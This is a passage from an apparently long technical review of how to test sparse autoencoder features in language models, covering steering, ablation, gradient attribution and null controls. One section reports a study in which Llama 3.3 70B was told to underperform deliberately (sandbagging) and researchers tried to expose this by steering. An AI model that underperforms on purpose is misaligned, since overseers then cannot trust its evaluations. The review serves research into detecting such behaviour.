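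Latents with high output scores steered better. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 tokens from the latent's list. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with output scores above 0.9, the average rose to 1.1–1.4, while dropping the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Some of this improvement is expected, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

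A more independent test was AxBench, where a language model judges the text. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 gave AxBench scores of 0.546 and 0.470, out of a maximum of 2, at two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Arad and colleagues also ran the benchmark without selection and got 0.293 and 0.387, so selection improved the score by 86% at the first layer and 21% at the second. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs at those layers. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain why their own scores without selection were higher than those.

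The network may use a latent even if its output score is low. For example, a latent in layer 8 fires on words like "primary" and has an output score of about 0.000005. Amplifying it didn't make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model instead wrote "school" many times, as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers evidently use this direction, and it seems to serve as a record of the immediately preceding text. The output score doesn't capture this effect because it is based only on the tokens on the latent's own list. The same may be true in the middle layers, where Arad and colleagues think latents may play intermediate roles. The output score is a good way to choose latents for steering, but using it to test whether the network uses a latent would rule out many that have real effects.

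### Why activation evidence can't settle the effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general mathematical explanation for the mismatch between what activates a latent and what the latent does. Running a network on ordinary text only shows how it responds to the activations that such text produces, while an intervention may produce activations that ordinary text does not.

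Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations, and every prompt in a sample gives a second coordinate of 4, as in (1, 4), (3, 4) and (6, 4). On these prompts, the output always equals the first coordinate. The rules $F = x_1$ and $F = x_1 + 50(x_2 - 4)$ both fit. If we steer by one unit along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the output rises by 0.6 under the first rule and by 40.6 under the second. If we change the 50 to −50, the second rule still fits the prompts, but the output falls by 39.4. Analyzing the original prompts can't tell us which of these will happen.

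Guo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of response functions, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign unless the average edit is a combination of differences between activations in the data. This result applies to every statistic that uses only activations and outputs on natural text, including correlations and differences between averages, which are often used to rank candidates.

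The result is strongest when the sample is small. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven prompts in a group. Eleven activations can differ from one another in at most ten dimensions, out of thousands, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. A large and varied collection of text would probably cover much more of the space.

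Researchers who have the network itself can avoid the problem, because they can compute its gradient. Let *H* stand for the activations on a prompt, *F*(*H*) for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(*H*) for the edit. The gradient ∇*F*(*H*) lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of *H* changes. The first-order effect of the edit, averaged over prompts, is the expected product of the two:

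$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation that training uses, is enough to compute it for every latent in the dictionary. It is an approximation because it treats the network's response as linear over the whole edit.

### Three sources of the gap

To measure how far activation evidence goes wrong, Guo and colleagues compare the attribution with the prediction of a linear probe. The probe is a regression of the output on how far the activation at the last token extends along the latent's direction. Its slope implies a certain change in output for a given edit. They prove that this implied change, ρ, differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

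$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

- The Stein residual comes from curvature. The probe draws one straight line through many prompts, but the intervention depends on the local slope at each prompt. If the response is curved, the two slopes can differ greatly.
- The omitted-variable term is the familiar problem of correlation and causation. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value in natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate finds a slope of 1, yet changing the first coordinate alone does nothing. SAEs often split one concept across several latents that fire together, so this could easily happen to a candidate.
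- The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on how active the latent is. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the output is sensitive to it only on that prompt, with a slope of 0.5. Removing it changes the output by −5 once in ten prompts, or −0.5 on average. Multiplying the average activation of 1 by the average slope of 0.05 suggests a change of only −0.05.

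The last term is zero for ordinary steering, because the edit is the same on every prompt. For ablation it is often large; in 52% of cases on GPT-2, it was larger than the part that depends only on averages.

### "In Turkey, people commonly speak"

Guo and colleagues illustrate the gap with Gemma-2-9B and a task about the languages of different countries. They use FDFI, a feature-importance method that ranks latents by how their activations relate to the output and accounts for dependence between latents. FDFI selects 39 latents. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the unedited model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349.

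Zero-ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first barely changes the probability, moving it to 0.353. Zero-ablating the latent ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. The size of the edit can't explain the difference, because removing the top-ranked latent changes the activations more, by a total length of 97 compared with 24 for the other.

The gradient predicted both results. In standardized units of log-probability, it predicted a change of 0.012 for the top-ranked latent and 0.224 for the other. The actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

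The effect of the 23rd latent was also in an unexpected direction, since removing it made the correct answer, "Turkish", more likely on this prompt. Removing it had a smaller effect in the same direction on two other prompts, raising the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462 and that of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629. None of these edits changed the model's top answer, so a researcher who read only the generated text might have concluded that neither latent had any effect.

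We shouldn't treat the example as typical, because the researchers chose it after seeing their overall results. Their rule required gradient-based selection to beat FDFI on the task, and only one case qualified. The example also includes a failure of the gradient method. In separate tests on the Italy prompt, the researchers removed the ten latents with the highest FDFI scores and ten chosen by the gradient method, removing each set all at once. The summed predictions were +0.176 for the FDFI set and +0.316 for the gradient set, but the actual changes were −0.142 and −0.066. Removing several latents at once can move the network far enough from its starting point that the linear approximation gets the sign wrong.

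### Results on four models

The broader evidence comes from GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as capital cities, antonyms and simple arithmetic. The probes greatly overestimated the effect of steering. For latents that Guo and colleagues chose for their large probe slopes, the slope was typically about 130 to 400 times the effect per unit of actual steering with small steps.

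For ablations of single latents, gradient predictions had the same sign as the actual change in 91–97% of cases, against 17–35% for the probes. The probes scored below 50% because they read only the last token, not because their signs were systematically reversed. When a latent is inactive at that token, they predict no change, which the researchers count as a miss. Probes that average over all the tokens mostly avoid this problem, but they were still unreliable, and their sign disagreed with the attribution in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

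Gradients are much less reliable for strong steering. Guo and colleagues checked, for 28 combinations of model and task, whether each method's top-ranked latent was the one with the largest steering effect. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28.

| Steering distance | Gradient | Probe slope | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the latent's score | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| One maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
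| Two maximum activations | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Five maximum activations | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At five times the maximum activation, the gradient has little advantage left. A backward pass takes little compute, so researchers can use it to choose which of several thousand candidates to test fully, but it can't replace a test at the steering strength they plan to use. The table also shows that the latents with the largest effects under strong steering are often not those with the largest effects in the network's normal range, which suggests that strong steering measures something different from the network's normal response.

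### Effects that depend on the context

Averaging over prompts assumes that a latent has roughly the same effect in each one. Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing the same latent in many contexts and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Few latents had effects that all pointed in one direction.

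Part of the reason is that some latents seem to be tied to an operation rather than a topic. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the model is given a string of random words, then the start of the string again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. A latent that helps with this copying would support "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next. They call such latents pointer-like and found that their effects were mostly scattered. Latents associated with a fixed fact, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, though these usually still covered several directions.

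If researchers track one token across all prompts, a copying latent may appear to do nothing, because it affects a different token each time. If they average the changes in all the tokens, the effects may largely cancel. Measuring the size of the change on each prompt before averaging avoids both problems. A copying latent can also be very important to the network's computation but useless for steering, because no fixed push produces a consistent result.

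### Can anything predict which latents will steer?

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, across five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability by how well automatic labels predicted the latents' activations. To measure steering, they used the AxBench procedure on 100 latents from each SAE.

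They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The result was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 latents active per token, where τ was 0.54. At about 520 active latents, τ was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

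Wang and colleagues then selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores more than doubled. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, they rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when selecting by output score. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering score fell to about 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

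This comparison is between whole SAEs, not individual latents, so it doesn't prove that a clear label is irrelevant to how one latent behaves. The researchers also grouped latents by how much they changed the model's confidence, measured steering in each group, and kept the best group for each SAE, which could have raised the scores by luck and added noise to the ranking. Even so, the findings give no reason to treat an interpretability score as a substitute for a causal test. They also fit the results on input and output features, since the interpretability score only measures what activates a latent.

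Khan and colleagues tried to predict the effect of steering from the decoder directions alone, without running the model. For each latent, they measured how close its direction was to those of its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary. They then found the lowest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark.

Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary needed less steering strength. The strongest rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546, for 73 latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.27. The measurements were much worse at predicting the actual strength than at ranking latents by it. In cross-validation, they explained at most 7% of the variation and sometimes did worse than guessing the average. This may be partly because Khan and colleagues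 tested only a few widely spaced strengths.

The method failed near the end of Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen3-8B the relationship was reversed, and crowded latents were more likely never to reach the threshold. Among the latents that did reach it, there was no relationship. The study tested only refusal, and it used only latents that were more active on safety prompts and had some effect on the output.

Crowded latents may steer easily because a push along one is also a push along its neighbors, which adds to the effect. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, for example, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 5 along the other. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of easy-to-steer latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbors of hard-to-steer ones. A latent could therefore pass a steering test for refusal even if the network's own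 refusals depend mainly on the directions around it.

### What a successful steer shows

If adding a latent's direction makes a model write about hair, then some later part of the network responds to that direction in a way that fits the label. Activations alone can't establish this, because a latent can activate on text about hair even if later layers ignore its direction.

Steering along a latent's direction can change the text even if the network doesn't normally use the direction that way. Steering often pushes the latent outside its normal range, including on text where it would be inactive. The network may respond in ways that play no part in its ordinary processing, just as pressing on a closed eye produces flashes of light from which we learn little about how people see. A hard enough push along a random direction can also change the text, so a steering result needs to be compared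 with results from random directions before it counts as evidence for the latent.

Ablation tests more directly than steering whether the network normally uses a latent, because it removes only what the latent contributes on text where it fires. If the output changes, the network depended on that contribution in some way. But the change can still be an artifact of the dictionary, as it seems to have been for many of the GPT-2 latents that Delisle and Tan removed.

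A failed ablation is also ambiguous. The output can stay the same even though the network was using the direction, because another latent may carry the same information or later layers may compensate for the loss. Removing several related latents together can reveal this redundancy, but the larger edit makes the result harder to attribute to any one of them. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect of an edit from whether a latent is necessary for a behavior, sufficient for it, or the only mechanism behind it.

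## Null controls for a single feature

An intervention can have the predicted effect for reasons unrelated to what the latent represents. An informal forum study, *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, illustrates the problem. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to get as many answers wrong as it could on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 hand-picked latents and calculated how much of the lost accuracy came back:

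$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

Pushing against a latent labeled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" recovered 24.7%, which on its own would look like a discovery. The researchers also picked five latents as controls because they seemed unrelated to the task. Amplifying one for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21.8%, and pushing against one for word problems about random selection recovered 26.3%, the most of any latent.

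Guessing could explain all three results. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which counts as a recovery of 21.9%. The best latent brought accuracy to about 26.9%, which is within sampling error of 25% on 1,000 questions. To score as low as 15.6%, the model has to recognize many right answers and avoid them. Any edit that disrupts this will bring accuracy back toward 25% without revealing hidden knowledge. The researchers suggest that steering may only have added targeted noise.

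A null control is a candidate that lacks the claimed content but goes through the same test. The emoticon latent served as the null control here, and without it, the result for the misrepresentation latent would have been easy to misread.

### What each null control rules out

An ideal null control would match the candidate feature in every way except the claimed content. No single control achieves this, so researchers choose one based on the alternative explanation they want to rule out.

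| Null control | How to build it | Explanation it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Draw a direction at random and scale it to the size of the candidate's edit | Any push of this size would have the effect | Nearly perpendicular to everything the network uses |
| Scrambled latent | Shuffle the coordinates of the decoder direction | The effect comes from having a few large coordinates, wherever they are | Also nearly perpendicular to the original |
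| Matched latent | Take another latent from the same SAE with a similar firing rate and activation size | Any equally active latent would have the effect | May be active on different tokens |
| Shuffled labels | Randomly reassign which examples have the concept, then repeat the procedure that produced the candidate | The procedure finds something in any data | The result can still resemble the candidate |
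| Direction matched on disturbance | Adjust a direction's strength until it changes unrelated outputs as much as the candidate does | The candidate simply disrupts the network more | Matches the amount of disruption, but not the kind |

Random directions are usually the easiest null to beat, because in a space of *n* dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about ±1/√*n* with any fixed direction. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B with a direction for resisting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The cosines had a standard deviation of only 0.014.

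Even so, random directions can have sizable effects. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each random direction until it disturbed unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did. The real direction then shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits on average (a logit is the score a model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities). About one in twenty random directions shifted it by more than 2.35 logits, over half the real direction's average effect.

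Matched latents are a more realistic comparison, because the SAE learned them from the same activations as the candidate. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used them to test latents tied to a single token in Gemma-2-2B. For each one, the researchers chose five other latents of similar activation size from the same SAE and ablated them at the same positions. Ablating the single-token latents lowered the relevant token's score, while ablating the controls barely changed it. Single-token latents had a larger effect than controls even in the quarter of latents with the smallest activations, so activation size can't explain the difference.

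Comparing a feature with a null control works only if the control is active on the tested tokens. A control that fires only on other tokens will appear to have no effect, even if its direction would have one when active.

Shuffling labels is a suitable control when the candidate feature was found by comparing labeled examples. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for latents in Qwen3-1.7B that were more active when the model answered introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, than when it wrote recipes or repair instructions. The largest difference for any latent was 31.55. When they divided the same texts into groups at random 200 times, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never came close to 31.55. This rules out chance, but the latent could still be responding to format or length, which also differ between introspective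 answers and recipes.

Matching on disturbance corrects a weakness of matching on length. Researchers measure the disturbance by running unrelated prompts with and without the edit and calculating the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities have moved:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^{2}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}F\,\mathbf{v}$$

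The approximation holds for small edits. **v** is the direction, *c* is the steering strength, and *F* is a matrix that measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Two directions of equal length can have very different values of $\mathbf{v}^{\top}F\mathbf{v}$. If one value is four times the other, the more sensitive direction causes the same disturbance at half the strength. Comparing the two at equal strength would make the more sensitive direction look special even if it were unrelated to the concept.

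### Enriched latents under ablation

The October 2026 study *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a test rejects meaningless candidates, and whether the candidates it accepts have the effects that their descriptions imply. It defines three rates:

- The null acceptance rate (NAR) is the share of null candidates that a descriptive test accepts.
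- The positive acceptance rate (PAR) is the share of known genuine candidates that the same test accepts.
- The consequence agreement rate (CAR) is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that also pass an independent test of their consequences.

For SAEs, the descriptive test required an enrichment above 4, and the consequence test used ablation. PAR is hard to measure in a blind search because nobody knows which latents are genuine.

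The researchers trained four SAEs, one each on layers 4 and 8 of Pythia-160M and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-410M. They split 1,200 Wikipedia passages, using 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to match latents with concepts and 20% for the ablations. A latent's concept was the next token with the highest enrichment where the latent fired. Because the ablations used separate articles, a match that arose by luck was unlikely to pass.

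#### Sixteen rejected nulls

In each setting, the researchers ran the enrichment test on four nulls: a random direction, a scrambled copy of the most enriched latent's decoder direction, a noisy copy of that direction, and the latent with the lowest nonzero firing rate. The test rejected all 16 nulls, for an NAR of zero. None had an enrichment above 1.2, while the most enriched latents scored between 137 and 187.

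This is weaker evidence for the enrichment test than it seems. The researchers acknowledge that the nulls "test little," and their measurement method probably explains why. The random, scrambled and noisy directions had no encoder to determine when they fired, so the researchers counted them as active wherever the network's activation had a positive component along them. Enrichment can never exceed 1 divided by the share of tokens on which a candidate fires. A direction active on half of all tokens therefore can't score above 2, even if it fires on every occurrence of the concept, and a threshold of 4 will reject it whatever it represents.

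The noisy copies had noise added with 0.6 times the length of the original direction. They kept a cosine of about 0.86 with the original, but enrichment fell from over 100 to about 1. In an earlier run, which defined concepts differently, a noisy copy passed in one setting, with an enrichment of 69. A null that fired as rarely as a real latent would be a harder test.

#### From 600 latents to 405

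For the ablation test, the researchers removed a latent's contribution and measured how much worse the network became at predicting the next token. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the average increase in loss where the next token is the latent's concept, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the average increase everywhere else. The score for latent *f* is the difference divided by its standard error, which the researchers estimated from the variation between passages:

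$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

A latent passes if $S_f$ is above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.30 on the concept and by 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, the score is 2.8 and the latent passes. If the standard error were 0.20, the score would be 1.4 and the latent would fail.

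Of the original 600 latents, 191 had concepts too rare to test, with fewer than the minimum of 30 appearances in the test articles. For 141 of these, the concept never appeared, and for the other 50 it appeared at most 24 times. Another 4 latents had no suitable matched control, which left 405. The 191 had nearly the same median enrichment as the testable latents (52.6 compared with 55.4), so excluding them probably didn't remove the weakest candidates.

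The researchers matched each of the 405 latents with three control latents from the same SAE that had similar firing rates and activation sizes but different top concepts. They tested the controls on the original latent's concept and applied a majority rule to the three results. They also ran positive controls, which are interventions that ought to work.

| Setting | Latents tested | Share that passed | Matched controls | Positive controls that passed | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
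|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 | | |

Overall, 183 of the 405 latents passed, giving a CAR of 0.45, compared with 0.005 for the matched controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.29 to 0.58 after accounting for latents that shared a concept. Counting the latents with rare concepts as failures would lower the CAR to 0.31.

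The majority rule made it harder for the controls to pass than for the latents, which had only one test each, but this hardly affects the result. When the researchers used only the first control for each latent, the control rate was 0.02, about what chance would produce with a cutoff of 1.96.

#### What the matched controls leave open

The more serious problem is that a latent with a different top concept will usually be inactive where the tested concept occurs, while the candidate is unusually active there. Ablating the candidate therefore disproportionately edits the tested positions, and equally large edits in a meaningless direction might also do more damage there than elsewhere. A stricter control would keep the candidate's activations but subtract $z_i\mathbf{r}$ instead of $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{r}$ is a random vector of the same length as $\mathbf{d}_i$.

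The researchers also added each latent's direction where the latent was inactive, and this improved prediction of the concept for 162 of the 183 latents that had passed the ablation test. This is some evidence against general damage. Random disruption would seldom make a particular token easier to predict, so most of these directions probably promote their concepts. But the test had no matched controls, so we don't know how often an unrelated latent would pass it.

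The researchers also revised their analysis after seeing the first result, so the final difference is not a clean test of a plan fixed in advance. They had committed to a specification on 1 September 2026, including a promise to withdraw the claim if the confidence interval included zero. The first run gave 0.46 for the latents and 0.07 for the controls. They then changed how they split the text, defined concepts, ablated latents, calculated standard errors and matched controls. The share of latents that passed barely changed, which is reassuring.

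### Positive controls and failed tests

A latent may fail an ablation test because it lacks the claimed effect or because the test can't detect that effect. Positive controls help distinguish the two. In the Pythia study, the researchers ablated the gradient of the concept token's score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. This should hurt prediction of the concept token more than prediction of other tokens.

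In both Pythia-160M settings, the controls had the intended effect, and the test detected 90% of them overall. In the Pythia-410M settings, many controls had the wrong effect. At layer 8, 93% of them did less damage to the concept than to other tokens, so they couldn't validate the test.

The problem at layer 8 seems to be largely with the controls. Only 7% of them passed, compared with 42% of the SAE latents, so the test could detect effects there. The controls may have failed because the network's activations often have a negative component along the gradient direction. Removing a negative component raises the concept's score instead of lowering it.

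Across the two settings with valid positive controls, the CAR is 0.40, compared with zero for the matched controls. The detection rate of 90% comes from positive controls that the researchers designed to influence the concept's score as directly as possible, so the test may still miss many weaker effects that the network relies on. The researchers also used the same score to choose the valid settings and to decide whether a control passes, which could inflate the detection rate.

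The result also depends on the intervention. When each latent was added where it had been inactive, 65% of the 405 latents passed, including 100 of the 222 that had failed under ablation. Counting a pass in either test raised the share from 45% under ablation alone to 70%. Some of that rise is expected because each latent had two chances to pass, and without matched controls for the second test we can't calculate how much of it is luck. Still, we shouldn't assume that the 222 latents that failed under ablation have no effect.

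A latent with a real effect can fail a test because it affects something other than the token the researchers assigned to it, even if its concept is common and no other latent duplicates its effect. For instance, a latent that helps the network track quotation marks could fail a test on the word that most often follows a quotation.

To show that a latent is inert, rather than just that a test found no effect, researchers have to choose the smallest effect that would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes effects that large or larger. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the outputs, texts and interventions they tried.

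Luo and colleagues' sycophancy direction failed a strict test, which required a direction to beat three kinds of null both on its average effect and on a measure of the examples where it worked worst. To check that the test could be passed, they tried a direction that ought to work, one that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed in both models they tested. But they note that they don't know how sensitive the worst-case measure is, and that failing the test doesn't show a direction is equivalent to the nulls.

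### Equalizing the size of the edit

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show how a comparison can change when two edits have the same strength setting but different sizes. They steered three small chat models with one latent, three latents together, and random directions, each at several strengths. They call this table of conditions a steering grid and argue that researchers who steer one latent at one typical strength see only one cell of it.

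One latent in Gemma-2-2B is labeled as an AI disclaiming human feelings. Steering it at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, which fits the label. But every answer also adopted a collective "we", which appeared in only 5.6% of normal answers. The text stayed coherent and nearly as varied as before. The original label did not mention the collective "we", and a test that counted only disclaimers would not have detected it.

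The three-latent experiment began in Qwen3-1.7B, using latents for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three together produced text that had the form of a recipe but was filled with invented codes, such as "Vc. 100+" as a quantity of tomato. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen concluded that the network can write meaningful content without any one of these latents but needs at least some of them.

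Steering with three directions at once makes a larger edit than steering with one at the same strength, so a stronger effect could come from size alone. The sum of three perpendicular unit directions has a length of √3, or about 1.73. For the three directions chosen in Llama-3.1-8B, their sum had a length of 1.789, so steering with all of them at a strength of 10 changed the activations by about 17.9. To match this size, the researchers also steered with one latent and with five random directions at a strength of 17.9. They measured damage on three ordinary tasks: a soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tire.

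| Edit in Llama-3.1-8B | Strength | Size of edit | Broken texts | Word variety compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents | −10 | 17.9 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One latent | −10 | 10 | 0.0% | 0.80 |
| One latent | −17.9 | 17.9 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions | −17.9 | 17.9 | 0.0% | 0.90 |
| Three latents | +10 | 17.9 | 0.0% | 0.42 |
| One latent | +17.9 | 17.9 | 0.0% | 0.79 |
| Random directions | +17.9 | 17.9 | 2.5% | 0.94 |

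At a strength of −10, steering the three latents together broke 5 of 24 texts, while steering the single latent broke none of 30. When the edits were the same size, the single latent broke 3 of 24 texts and reduced word variety just as much. So the size of the edit can explain most or all of the joint effect for suppression in Llama. With amplification, the three latents still reduced word variety much more than the single latent.

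In Qwen, when the edits distorted the activations by similar amounts, editing the three latents together produced invented codes in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 1 of 90 for a single latent. The confidence intervals overlapped slightly, so the claim that the network needs these latents jointly has only partial support.

The difference between latents and random directions held up better. No text broke when the researchers suppressed random directions in Llama. In Qwen, the search for invented codes flagged only 6 of 2,400 texts steered with 50 random directions, and most of those 6 were false alarms, such as the ordinary abbreviation "fiscal year (FY)". In Gemma, amplifying three latents broke 58.3% of ordinary texts, while edits of the same size along random directions broke 1.7%.

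Many SAE directions might be more disruptive than random ones, so beating random directions doesn't show that the latents' labels explain the damage. To check this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen assembled five other sets of three latents in Qwen that were active on ordinary tasks but had no particular connection with introspection. With edits of the same size, these sets broke between 8.3% and 54.2% of texts, compared with 4.2% for the original three, but none of their 360 texts contained invented codes. The invented codes were therefore specific to the original latents, even though general damage was not. Random directions alone couldn't have shown this difference.

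A simple check for broken text can miss considerable damage, including damage from a null direction. The automatic check looked for very short outputs, a word repeated at least six times in a row, and long runs of a single character. In Qwen, it flagged none of the texts produced by amplifying the three latents, even though word variety had fallen to 0.35 of normal and every text reused phrases. Random directions at the strength used for comparison in Qwen cut word variety to 0.65 of normal.

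### Three null families at once

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) has the strictest design among these studies, comparing each steering direction with three families of nulls. The directions come from contrastive activation addition, not an SAE. This method takes pairs of answers, one that shows a behavior and one that doesn't, subtracts the activations within each pair, and averages the differences. The study covers seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models.

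Raj chose a layer and strength for each direction, limiting how much the model's general abilities could suffer, and fixed these choices before measuring the effect on new questions. This gave 109 distinct interventions. Steering shifted an average of 12.4 percentage points of probability toward the intended answer, almost the same as on the questions used to choose the settings, so the effect did not come from picking lucky settings.

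For each intervention, Raj drew 20 directions from each null family:

- Random directions had the same length and strength as the real one. The real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of these nulls in 105 of 109 cases.
- Shuffled directions came from the same pairs of answers, but with the two answers in each pair swapped at random. The real direction beat the 97.5th percentile in 79 cases.
- Random directions matched on disturbance had strengths that Raj adjusted until they changed the output on 48 prompts about other behaviors as much as the real direction did, to within 10%. The real direction beat the 97.5th percentile in 92 cases.

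The average effect of each null family was close to zero. With only 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is a rough estimate, and Raj treats these comparisons as descriptive, not as significance tests. The nulls also used a layer chosen to suit the real direction, which gives that direction some advantage.

Raj describes matching on disturbance as the stronger control, but the shuffled directions were the hardest to beat. Luo and colleagues found a likely reason in their own experiments. Suppose every pair of answers differs in exactly the same direction, **d**. Randomly swapping the answers in some pairs and then averaging the differences gives a shorter vector that still points along **d** or directly away from it. Scaling it back to full length gives either **d** or its exact opposite.

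Real pairs are less uniform, but Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern. They give an approximate formula for how much the shuffled directions resemble the original. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the difference for pair *i* and **u** is the unit vector along the average difference, then

$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\mathbf{u})}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert)}$$

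where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't automatically solve the problem. For the sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B, the formula gave 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. About a quarter of the 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Four had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8.

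This makes a shuffled direction a poor example of a meaningless one. Shuffled directions that point the same way as the original tend to increase the behavior, and those that point the opposite way tend to reduce it, so their average effect can be near zero even if many have large effects. A candidate may fail to beat them because some are nearly identical to it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the shuffled directions and the original with the results. They add that the overlap doesn't by itself invalidate the significance test, but it limits what can be concluded from a failure.

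Researchers can test an SAE latent against random directions of equal length and directions matched on disturbance, just as Raj does. The matched directions are more useful if they come from other latents in the same SAE, since many unrelated latents are more disruptive than random directions. Shuffling labels is less useful because an SAE learns its decoder directions without labels, so shuffling doesn't change them. Shuffling can test whether a difference between two sets of text was strong enough to justify selecting the latent, but researchers still need other directions for comparison to test the latent's effect.

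## Null controls for a whole dictionary

The controls in the previous section test one latent at a time. Researchers usually judge a whole SAE by its averages, such as how much of the variance it explains or how well automatic labels predict its latents' activations. A high average is a reason to trust the candidates from that dictionary only if a dictionary with nothing to find would score lower. Several studies have checked this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing, or by fixing part of an SAE at random values. Others have retrained the same SAE from a new random start to see which latents reappear.

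### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on it has no learned features to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on normal Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions:

| Version | What the researchers changed | What remains |
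|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | They used the weights from before training | A fixed random vector for each token |
| All weights redrawn | They replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance | The overall scale of the trained weights, and a fixed random vector for each token |
| All but the embeddings redrawn | They did the same, but kept the trained vectors with which tokens enter the network and the trained output matrix | Whatever the network had learned about single tokens |
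| Noise control | They kept the trained weights, but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred | The trained weights, with no information about the text |

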